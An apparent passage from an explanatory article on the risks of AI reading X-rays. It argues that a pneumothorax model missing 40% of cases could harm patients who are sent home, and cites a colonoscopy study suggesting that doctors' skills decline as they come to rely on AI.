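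A poor reading can harm patients even where radiologists are scarce. Suppose a clinic has no other way to detect pneumothorax and uses a model that finds 60% of cases. Those patients may benefit, but the other 40% may be worse off if staff send them home because of the model's negative result. Without the model, staff might have referred them anyway based on their breathing and oxygen level. A trial in such clinics would need to compare patients' outcomes with and without the model, not just the model's answers with a radiologist's.

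Relying on AI may also weaken doctors' own skills. In a Polish colonoscopy study cited by The Decoder, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and in 22.4% after they had begun using it regularly. The study was observational and examined a different skill, so the same may not happen with X-rays. If it did, radiologists would gradually become worse at catching errors in the model's drafts, and hospitals would have fewer people able to take over when the software failed.
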